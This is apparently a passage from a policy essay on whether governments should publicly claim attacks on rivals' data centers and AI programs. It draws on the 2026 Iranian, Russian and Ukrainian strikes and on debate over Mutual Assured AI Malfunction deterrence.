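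The sequence of events in the April attack fits tying hands, because Iran made a public threat, its enemies ignored it, and Iran then said it had carried it out. But the Guards may well have attacked without the threat, since they had attacked Amazon a month earlier without any reported threat. The threat was also poorly designed for coercion. Iran wanted the United States and Israel to stop killing Iranians, which a cloud computing company couldn't make them do. The two governments had a day or two to comply, and they kept bombing.

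Audience cost theory also assumes that people at home can tell whether their leader has kept his word. Most Iranians probably heard about the Oracle strike from official media and had no way to check it. Dubai's denial isn't conclusive either, since the Gulf states want to look like a safe place to invest. A leader can satisfy an audience that can't check his claims by announcing a strike that never happened or exaggerating a small one. In the worked example, this would reduce the audience cost of not striking again from 30 to 0 and the chance of a second strike from 0.5 to 0.2. The rival can see whether its data center was hit, so it would soon learn that the leader's promises commit him to very little.

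The vow of April 2 was too vague to test, since "more severely" could mean a bigger missile or another company. In July, the Guards gave the attack on the power plant as their reason, not the vow. They also claimed in July to have destroyed infrastructure at a facility they had said they destroyed in April. They may have meant different buildings, Amazon may have made repairs, or one of the claims may have been untrue.

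The United States signed a memorandum of understanding with Iran in June, but it collapsed within days, according to Fortune's *Senior Iranian official threatens to attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities* (2026). The signing is weak evidence that the data center attacks put effective pressure on the United States, because RUSI identifies the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, a shipping route for much of the world's oil, as Iran's main way of imposing economic costs on its enemies.

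### What companies and Gulf governments changed

Amazon advised customers to move their work to data centers outside the conflict area, and at the end of April it was still telling them that its UAE region could not support them reliably. In September it concluded that it could not restore the data stored only at two of the damaged sites, though most customers had resumed operations elsewhere, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Customers who moved their work did so because the buildings no longer functioned, which is brute force in Schelling's terms. Amazon has committed to replacing the damaged equipment, which suggests that fear of another attack has not driven it out of the region.

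Plans for larger sites may have changed more. Developers originally planned a ten-square-mile site for Stargate UAE, an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that Iran has explicitly threatened. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a September Reuters report that the project is under review. The Council also notes that insuring assets in the Gulf has become more expensive.

If the UAE builds a smaller campus because of the Iranian attacks, Iran will have slowed the construction of AI infrastructure, though that was not its aim. The public claims may have contributed little to this. An investor deciding whether to build in Abu Dhabi needs to know that Iranian drones can reach the site and that the war might resume. The March 1 attacks showed that the drones could reach it before the Guards had vowed anything. A review could also lead to a better defended campus rather than a smaller one. Chris McGuire,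 who worked on technology policy in the Biden administration, suggested after the attacks that data centers in the Middle East might need missile defense.

### New threats in October and November

Around October 11, Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, threatened attacks on the region's data centers, AI sites and communications cables if heavy fighting returned, according to Fortune. Later that month, Vedomosti's *Иран пригрозил ударами по дата-центрам в Персидском заливе* (2026), a Russian news report, reported a threat to attack such sites in seven Gulf countries if the United States and Israel resumed their attacks. On November 30, i24NEWS's *Iran threatens to target US companies’ data centers if war resumes* (2026) reported that Iran's top security official had told CNN that the targets would include AI facilities under construction.

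These threats make more sense than the one in March. Iran is asking the United States and Israel not to start something, which both can do, and implying that it will leave the data centers alone in return. The earlier attacks also give Iran's enemies good reason to believe that it can carry out the threats.

By the end of November Iran was still saying what it would do if the war resumed, so it had not yet had to carry out the threat or back down. We would expect this if the threat were working, but the United States had other reasons to hold back. ABC News' *Ukraine steps up strikes on Russia's tech infrastructure* (2026) reports that record diesel prices, which the war had helped cause, were worrying President Trump before the midterm elections.

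Rezaei also said that valuable American assets in the UAE were not yet on Iran's target list (Verpeta, 2026, *Иран пригрозил уничтожить IT-объекты США в регионе при возобновлении ударов*). But Iran had hit two American data centers there in March and then publicly listed American technology companies as targets. Rezaei may have meant other assets. If not, he was quietly setting aside a public threat only six months old, which is easier when few people at home are keeping track.

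### Russia and Ukraine

Russia stepped up its strikes on Ukrainian data centers in mid-September 2026, according to an assessment by the US-based Institute for the Study of War summarized in NV's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine's digital infrastructure* (2026). An attack on September 23 disrupted the internet for about 100,000 households in Kyiv. By October 8 Russian forces had damaged or destroyed data centers belonging to at least eight companies.

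Russia's Defense Ministry openly claimed the strikes. On September 26 it said the data centers handled intelligence for Ukraine's armed forces, and the next day it posted a picture of a drone captioned "Digital detox" with the comment "Mandatory!" (Meduza, *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’*, 2026). It also named sites run by Omega Telecom and Kyivstar as targets (Xinhua, *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military*, 2026). A member of parliament said Ukrainian authorities had seen no evidence of damage to military communications, and the Institute for the Study of War thought Russia was trying to damage the economy.

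These statements contained a justification and a joke, but no demand. Ukraine therefore had nothing it could comply with to end the strikes on its data centers, and Russia had made no promise that it could later break. So although Russia acknowledged its use of force about as publicly as a government can, it doesn't seem to have committed itself to anything.

Ukraine's first public response was defensive. On September 25 President Volodymyr Zelensky announced extra protection for data centers. In a video address soon afterwards he said Ukraine was preparing countermeasures to Russia's plans, as Skuratov reported in *Зеленський попередив про російські удари по дата-центрах і планах Путіна на 2027-й* (2026). The reports of these two statements do not mention a threat against data centers in Russia.

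Overnight on October 8, Ukrainian drones set fire to a data center in Sasovo, a town southeast of Moscow. It belonged to Yandex, Russia's largest technology company. The Moscow Times' *Ukrainian Drones Hit Yandex Data Center After Wave of Russian Attacks* (2026) called this the first confirmed strike on Russian data infrastructure since the 2022 invasion. The site housed two of the three supercomputers that train Yandex's AI model, according to Kanchwala's *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days* (2026). A second attack partly disabled a Yandex site in the Kaluga region the next day, and a third shut down one in Vladimir on October 11. Within days Ukraine also hit a data center that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was building.

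### What Zelensky admitted

Reporters asked Zelensky about the Sasovo strike that evening. "We always respond in mirror fashion," he said, in a translation of the remarks in Channel 24's *Україна не відповідає дітям,* (2026). He added that Russia had been hitting Ukraine's data centers and still was. "We hit back. I can't give you all the details," he said, according to Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox.’* (2026). Meduza reported this as an acknowledgment of the strike, while Kanchwala wrote that Zelensky had not claimed it. Either reading is reasonable, because he accepted responsibility for hitting back without naming a site. He later took some credit for the results, suggesting that the strikes had reduced Russian bot activity on social media, a claim others disputed.

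Zelensky may have withheld the details because he was concerned about an ally's reaction. Trump had been urging him for weeks to stop striking Russian energy sites, and the day before the Vladimir attack, Trump said Ukraine should get a new leader. But Ukraine also had military reasons for secrecy, and it kept attacking.

Zelensky also went beyond describing a past attack when he said that Ukraine "always" responds this way. If Ukraine answers in kind, it will hit Russian data centers for as long as Russia hits Ukrainian ones, and it should stop if Russia stops. This was the closest any of the three governments came in 2026 to combining a public promise to strike data centers again with an assurance during the fighting itself. The commitment was still loose, because Zelensky set no deadline, named no targets, and said that Ukraine would never answer the killing of children in kind.

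The later strikes fit this rule, but they are poor evidence that Zelensky felt bound by it. Drones hit Kaluga the day after he spoke, so the military had probably already planned that attack. He also had reason to hit back even without a public promise, because Russia was bombing Kyiv every day.

### How Moscow described the attacks

Yandex's first public notice about Sasovo mentioned a power outage but no drones, according to *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (Antoniuk, 2026). The regional governor said a roof had caught fire at a local company he didn't name. This reticence resembles Syria's after the 2007 raid, but it couldn't last, because millions of people use Yandex. By late morning Yandex had confirmed the drone attack. After the Vladimir strike, people in dozens of Russian cities could not order taxis or use banking services.

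The Kremlin was slower to speak about retaliation. On October 13 its spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said only that Yandex was dealing with the consequences and that the government was discussing the matter, according to RIA Novosti's *Песков* (2026). Two days later President Vladimir Putin said that Russia was already retaliating. "They took the first step and we began to answer," he said, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin Vows Retribution for Attacks on Russian Data Centers* (2026). If he meant the first step in attacking data centers, he was wrong, because Russia had been hitting Ukrainian ones since September.

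Zelensky's public claim probably did little to provoke the other side, because most of the embarrassment came from the damage itself. Yandex had confirmed the attack hours before he spoke, and the public would have known from the outages that something was wrong even if he had denied everything.

This might not be true of a data center that only trains AI models. Such a site could burn down without disrupting everyday services such as taxi rides, which would give the government more room to blame an electrical fault. A public claim by the attacker could therefore make a much larger difference than it did in Russia.

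Putin's answer also committed him to very little. Russia was bombing Ukraine both before and after the Yandex strikes, so he could describe almost any later attack as the retaliation. This makes it hard to tell whether Russia retaliated for the data centers or just said that it had. The Chinese government's announcements that its forces had driven off American ships worked in a similar way.

It is also unclear whether attacks on data centers slowed after October. According to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026), the sites Ukraine hit that month held about 11% of Russia's data center capacity. By November 11 their owners had restored most services, though full repairs could take up to six months, and Yandex had permanently lost about 3% of the affected cloud customers' data. Even if the strikes became rarer, deterrence would be only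 one possible reason. By October 11 three of Yandex's five data centers had been damaged, which left Ukraine fewer targets, and Russia may have moved air defenses to protect the other two.

### Threats that are believable but still fail

Amazon and Yandex both began repairing their sites while the enemy was plainly able and willing to hit them again. The worked example suggests why a believable threat may not be enough during a war. Suppose the two governments are already fighting, which makes any further strike worth 60 more to the striker's leader. The value to him of striking again, w, then ranges from −20 to 80, so there is an 80% chance that he will attack a rebuilt site even if he has promised nothing. The rival expects to lose 10 by rebuilding.

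But if the rival left the site in ruins, the same leader would still have an 80% chance of hitting another part of its AI program, since the war gives him reason to hit whatever he can. The rival loses 15 from each such strike, so it loses 12 on average by leaving the site in ruins, and it rebuilds. A public promise with an audience cost of 30 would make a second strike on the site certain and raise the loss from rebuilding to 15. But if the rival's leader would also lose 5 at home for visibly giving in, his loss from giving in rises to 17, and he still rebuilds.

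In peacetime, a rival could more plausibly make itself safe by complying. It might also be less sure who had attacked it, so it would learn more from a claim. The governments that claimed attacks in 2026 were all obvious suspects already, and their targets were not leaders in AI. The Council on Foreign Relations cites an estimate that Russia is three to five years behind the United States and China, and expects the Yandex strikes to have minimal effect on the global race. A government that could lose its lead in AI if a site stayed in ruins would have more to gain from rebuilding than Yandex or Amazon did, and probably more reason to retaliate.

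## Claiming an attack on a rival's AI program

The governments that attacked data centers in 2026 were already at war, whereas Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) concerns countries at peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect major powers to sabotage any rival that comes close to having superintelligence, AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, to itself. They reason that a country that controlled it alone might dominate all the others, and a country that lost control of it might endanger them all.

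The threatened attacks range from mild to severe, in what strategists call an escalation ladder. An attacker might begin with covert operations that spoil a model's training, then move to open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centers. At the top of the ladder, it would threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues advise states to make the ladder clear in advance, so that each knows how far the others are ready to go.

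This advice concerns what governments say before an attack. The chapter on deterrence does not discuss whether the attacker should admit it afterwards.

### What the critics say about public commitment

None of the critics covered here discusses whether an attacker should claim its attack, and neither does the reply that Hendrycks co-wrote in September 2025, but several of their arguments are relevant to it.

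Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrast mutual sabotage with nuclear deterrence. A missile launch is unmistakable, but a country can approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. They discuss one kind of acknowledgment, in which the threatened government admits that it is negotiating under threat. Its opponents could call this weakness and giving in to blackmail, which might prevent a settlement in the country's interest. Antiwar feeling could also push the government to settle when it shouldn't.

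Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also puts numbers on the proposal in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, which imagines that the United States leads in AI and China threatens sabotage. Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States built superintelligence alone. If so, Delaney gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25%.

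Publicity would probably affect the last of these figures most, because submitting to sabotage may look weak. If a public claim lowered that figure to 40%, the overall chance would fall to about 17%. But a claim could also raise the figure by making China's threats easier to believe. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little.

Delaney comes closest to discussing claimed attacks in a remark about hidden malicious code. China might plant such code in an American training run, or merely say that it had, and either could stop the United States from trusting its own models. Even a false claim could therefore do damage, but it would create no audience cost because it contains no promise.

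*Refining MAIM* (2025), by the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), focuses more on whether a rival would believe the threat. It argues that the diplomatic consequences and the danger of escalation give a rival reason to doubt that a government would attack openly. Escalating one step at a time might show determination, but the essay does not consider whether the attacker would have to admit to the early steps for this to work.

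Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, describes a related difficulty. A government can strengthen a threat by showing what it can do, but it has strong reasons to keep its military AI secret. Lonergan does not discuss claiming an attack either.

Mazarr, another critic, proposes the opposite public commitment in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a formal pledge by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI programs to stop their progress. Mazarr accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for such pledges to be enough alone. A government that had made the pledge could hardly claim an attack afterwards, so it might discourage open attacks more than secret ones.

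In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that MAIM doesn't depend on knowing who carried out an attack. A government that expects sabotage has less reason to pay for a huge training run, whoever the saboteur is. But they also want states to communicate through sabotage, taking increasingly severe steps to show their discomfort and their willingness to go further. If all other communication failed, the rival would learn from the early steps that it had crossed a line.

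These two arguments are hard to reconcile. Anonymous sabotage can make a project less worthwhile, but it can't show that a particular government is willing to go further. The rival might not recognize a spoiled training run as sabotage. An attack can work as a message only if the rival's leader knows who carried it out and what provoked it, but the general public doesn't need to know either.

### The case for a public claim

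Nobody has tested the effects of publicly claiming an attack on an AI program, so the arguments for and against doing so are inferences from theory and from other kinds of conflict.

A public claim reaches people whom a private message to the rival's leader would miss. Other countries with AI programs would learn that the same could happen to them. So would companies, which Lonergan thinks a government may need to deter instead of the rival state. In the Gulf in 2026, investors could judge the danger from the damage alone, but a spoiled training run leaves no visible damage, so outsiders might learn of it only if someone told them.

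The attacker can also use a claim to state a rule. After an unexplained attack, the rival has to guess what the attacker objected to, which could be the size of the data center, a military contract or the kind of research done there. If the rival guesses wrong, it may give up something harmless and continue the work the attacker feared.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect international norms to change as governments come to understand the dangers of superintelligence, until states can easily justify such sabotage at home and abroad. They don't say so, but a government can't publicly justify an attack it won't admit to. Wildeford and Delaney observe that training AI now seems normal, while firing missiles at data centers seems unacceptable. For that to change, some government will have to defend an attack openly, and the first to do so will probably face the most condemnation.

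If several countries could have carried out an attack, silence could also lead the victim to retaliate against the wrong one. Delaney thinks Russia might have more reason than China to attack American data centers, because it can't otherwise compete in AI. Wildeford and Delaney warn that advanced AI could imitate the coding style and methods of another country's hackers. A claim would clear the innocent suspects if the victim believed it, but a government that wanted to look powerful could claim an attack that someone else had carried out.

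Concealed sabotage carries a further danger. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that a government might enter a confrontation without knowing that secret cyberattacks have compromised its systems. Both sides could then go to war expecting to win. A private message would correct the victim's mistake as well as a public one would, but either would also let the victim repair the damage.

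Only a leader who publicly claims the attack can stake his standing with voters on a second strike, by promising to carry one out. This would partly answer MIRI's doubt about will, since a rival might otherwise see one raid as a gamble that the attacker won't repeat.

### The case against a public claim

If the attacker claimed the strike, the leader of the attacked country would have to respond in public and would lose what may be his best excuse for complying. Delaney suggests that a government could slow its AI program under threat of sabotage and say that it was acting on its own safety concerns. That explanation would be plausible if people at home had heard no threat, but it will sound like an excuse for obeying if another government has just publicly bombed a data center and forbidden anyone to rebuild it.

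The attacked government may also have promised to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative policy in which the United States would protect its AI programs and commit in advance to massive retaliation against any attack on them. They call this policy risky. They also note that the United States declared in a 2018 nuclear policy review that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

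If someone then attacks and stays silent, the American president can say that investigators aren't yet sure who did it. A public claim takes away that excuse. The president now has to retaliate or break his word, and if he retaliates, an attacker who has promised to answer any retaliation faces the same choice. Either promise might have prevented a war by deterring the other side, but after the first attack, the two together make it hard for either leader to stop.

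A leader who claims an attack can't control how people in the rival country interpret his words, either. The summary of *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that American policymakers use a simulated crisis to work out when and how they might intervene against a Chinese effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people at a wide variety of tasks. It does not call for air strikes. About two weeks after the report came out, WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026), a German news story, called it a crazy proposal to bomb China's AGI data centers in its headline. If a government had already bombed such a data center, even a carefully limited statement about the attack would probably be misread more badly.

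The state must then enforce its promise, but data centers can reopen, and companies can move training elsewhere or spread it over several sites. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Cyberattacks have limits too, and MIRI cites Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges but probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached.

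According to MIRI, players representing the United States and China in war games about advanced AI have commonly sabotaged each other's programs in secret. Both programs slowed, but neither stopped. The games were few, and the players risked nothing by losing. Still, the pattern resembles the secret air war over Korea. A public claim could turn such routine sabotage into a contest that each leader has to be seen to win.

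Hendrycks and Khoja have a good reply to the complaint that sabotage only delays a determined rival. They argue that delay is worth having, that a rival expecting attacks must spend money on protecting its sites that it could have spent on research, and that the largest data centers give off too much heat to go underground easily. But these arguments support sabotage more than they support a public promise to repeat it. A five-month delay counts as a success if nobody has claimed the raid, but a leader who has told voters that the program will never restart will fail publicly when it does, unless he attacks again.

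A rule stated in public also applies to the country that states it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think preventive war is particularly plausible when a country can't credibly commit not to use AGI to dominate others. A government that wrecks its rival's program while continuing its own makes the rival fear being dominated. Delaney likewise expects the United States to escalate if China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead with its own. A leader who accepted the same limits at home would be easier to believe, but he would have to impose them on his own companies soon after ordering a raid meant to keep his country ahead.

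Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) summarizes a separate argument by Fearon that AGI will not overturn mutual nuclear vulnerability. If he is right, a country that falls behind in AI can still deter an attack on itself, so it has less reason to strike its rival's data centers. A threat to strike them would therefore need a larger audience cost to be believable.

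### Whether the audience can see a broken promise

A promise binds a leader only if the audience can tell when he has broken it. If the rival crosses the forbidden line and voters don't find out, the leader can let it pass without losing their support. In the worked example, the public promise stops deterring the rival once voters have less than a two-in-three chance of finding out.

Deterrence in general doesn't need an informed public. A rival may hold back because the striker's spies could find out what it is doing in its laboratories. An audience cost adds to deterrence only if the striker's public would find out too, and the rival expects them to.

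Voters would find it very hard to see the activity that most worries Hendrycks and Khoja, fully autonomous AI research, in which a huge number of AI systems design the next generation without people. They propose making this a red line, a threshold that would provoke sabotage. MIRI objects that progress towards it is gradual, as each new model speeds up researchers a little more. Any model that programs better will probably also be better at AI research, so a country can approach the line without intending to. Developers can also improve a model considerably after training it. They can't reliably predict what their own next model will do, and a foreign government has to judge from a distance.

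AI systems already write much of the software behind new AI, which Rendall and colleagues describe as arguably an early stage of this process. A leader who promised to strike when research became "fully" automated would therefore have to judge how much human supervision remained in a foreign laboratory. CNAS says the arrival of AGI may be "neither discrete nor observable". If so, a leader who had promised to prevent it could deny for months that it had happened.

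Intelligence agencies could be wrong as well as late. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that computing power, chips and data centers may not be reliable measures of progress. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that needed far less money and infrastructure than its American competitors. A government watching only for large data centers could miss the next such advance. It could also mistake a stockpile of chips for a race to superintelligence when the rival was preparing an ordinary cloud computing service.

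A public promise makes the second mistake more dangerous. Suppose a newspaper publishes satellite photographs of new construction near the wrecked data center. The leader's spies tell him the building is a warehouse, but he can't prove it without exposing them. Opposition politicians accuse him of letting the rival cheat. He may then attack a rival that has complied, and other governments will conclude complying is no protection. Without the promise, he would still face some criticism, but nobody could accuse him of breaking his word.

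Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't require precise red lines. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force, and no rival has tested exactly where that line is. Laws also use vague words such as "reasonable" and still affect how people behave. Delaney gives the similar example of Russia, which is more cautious because it doesn't know what its aircraft would have to do for a NATO country to shoot them down.

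In all these examples the threshold is vague, but the event is easy to see. Everyone notices when the power grid fails, radar shows a jet crossing a border, and a court hears evidence from both sides before deciding what was reasonable. With automated AI research, the public may not know whether anything has happened. A vague threshold can make a rival cautious, but doubt about whether the rival has crossed it mostly gives the leader who threatened to strike an excuse to do nothing.

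The striker's leader could forbid something easier to see. MIRI recommends earlier red lines, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centers, and accepts that this would delay some of the benefits of AI. But visible activities are only loosely connected to the danger. One participant interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) said that a more concrete red line becomes "more decoupled" from the risk it stands for. Another called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

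The table applies this to three rules that the leader might announce after the raid.

| What the leader forbids | What his voters could see | How the rival could advance without breaking the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the damaged data center | Construction work, in satellite photographs | Move the surviving chips to other sites |
| Running any data center above a certain size | Large buildings and power lines, but not what they are used for | Use several smaller sites, or find more efficient methods |
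| Fully automating AI research | Almost nothing | Automate most of the work and keep people nominally in charge |

The leader can bind himself most firmly to the first rule, though it would do the least to slow the rival. A public promise to enforce the last rule would hardly bind him, even though that rule addresses the danger directly.

If both governments had agreed to let an outside body inspect their data centers, its inspectors could make a breach visible, and the striker's leader would find their report hard to ignore. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand such inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The argument may not be entirely circular, since a government could threaten to hit any large data center that refuses inspectors, and everyone can see a refusal.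 But carrying out that threat would mean attacking sites that might be harmless.

### Four ways to handle the same strike

Suppose the government in the hypothetical case has wrecked its rival's largest data center overnight, killing nobody. It could claim the raid publicly, acknowledge it only to the rival's leader, refuse to confirm or deny it, or wait years before claiming it. No government is known to have faced this choice after attacking a rival's leading AI program, so the comparison below is inferred from other fields.

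| | What it commits the striker to | The striker's way out | The rival's way out | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public claim | Nothing by itself, but another strike if the leader adds a promise | An excuse that voters accept | A limited reprisal, or control of the news | India's strikes on Pakistan |
| Private acknowledgment | If it includes a threat, another strike in the eyes of the rival's leader and a few insiders | Dropping the matter quietly | Blaming an accident, or citing safety concerns for a slowdown | Roosevelt's private threats over Alaska |
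| Non-denial | Nothing | Saying no more | Professing not to know who did it | Israel's comments in the year after its 2007 raid on Syria |
| Claim made years later | Little about the original target, but perhaps similar strikes elsewhere | As for non-denial until the claim | As for non-denial until the claim | Israel's admission of that raid in 2018 |

A leader who publicly claims a raid can limit his commitment by describing the target, giving a reason that applies only to that site, and calling the operation complete. He is then free to ignore any rebuilding, but he gives up the extra credibility that was the main reason for going public. If he instead announces a general rule, he gains some credibility but has to explain every later case in which he doesn't act. In both cases, the rival's leader has few ways to avoid responding, because his own people know who attacked.

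Private acknowledgment suits forbidden activities that only intelligence agencies can detect. The striker's envoy could name a research project and describe what the striker knows about it. The public doesn't have to see a breach, because the penalty for an empty private threat comes from the rival's leader and a few insiders at home, though that penalty may be small. The envoy could also promise to leave the rest of the program alone.

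The leaders of the United States and China discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS. The channel might make it easier to admit sabotage privately, but it is unclear whether either side would use it that way. The recipient could publish the admission, and an admission that stayed private would not warn other countries and companies as a public claim would.

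Non-denial leaves both leaders the most room. It is also closest to what Hendrycks and Khoja describe when they say deterrence doesn't depend on attribution. But the rival has to work out what it is supposed to stop doing, and it may blame another country. How much room each leader has depends on the method of attack. The rival can plausibly claim ignorance after a spoiled training run, but many people may take a refusal to comment on a drone raid as an admission, as Bloch and McManus expect of silence in general.

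A claim made years later worked reasonably well for Israel because Syria never rebuilt its reactor. By 2018 Israel could admit the strike as a warning to other countries without forcing anyone to respond to a fresh humiliation. AI develops too quickly for such a late claim to restrain the original rival. The data center in the invented case would reopen in about five months, and Hendrycks and Khoja report that most projections allow months to years between automated AI research and superintelligence. Until the government spoke, a delayed claim would be the same as non-denial, and by the time it did speak, the contest might be over.

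A government can also take these courses in sequence. It can begin with non-denial, send a private message the next day, and make a public claim a month later if the rival ignores the message. Because a public claim can't be taken back, waiting has some value even for a leader who expects to go public eventually. He loses part of that advantage if the rival publishes proof first, because he then has to answer questions at a time he didn't choose, possibly after telling his allies that he knew nothing about the raid.
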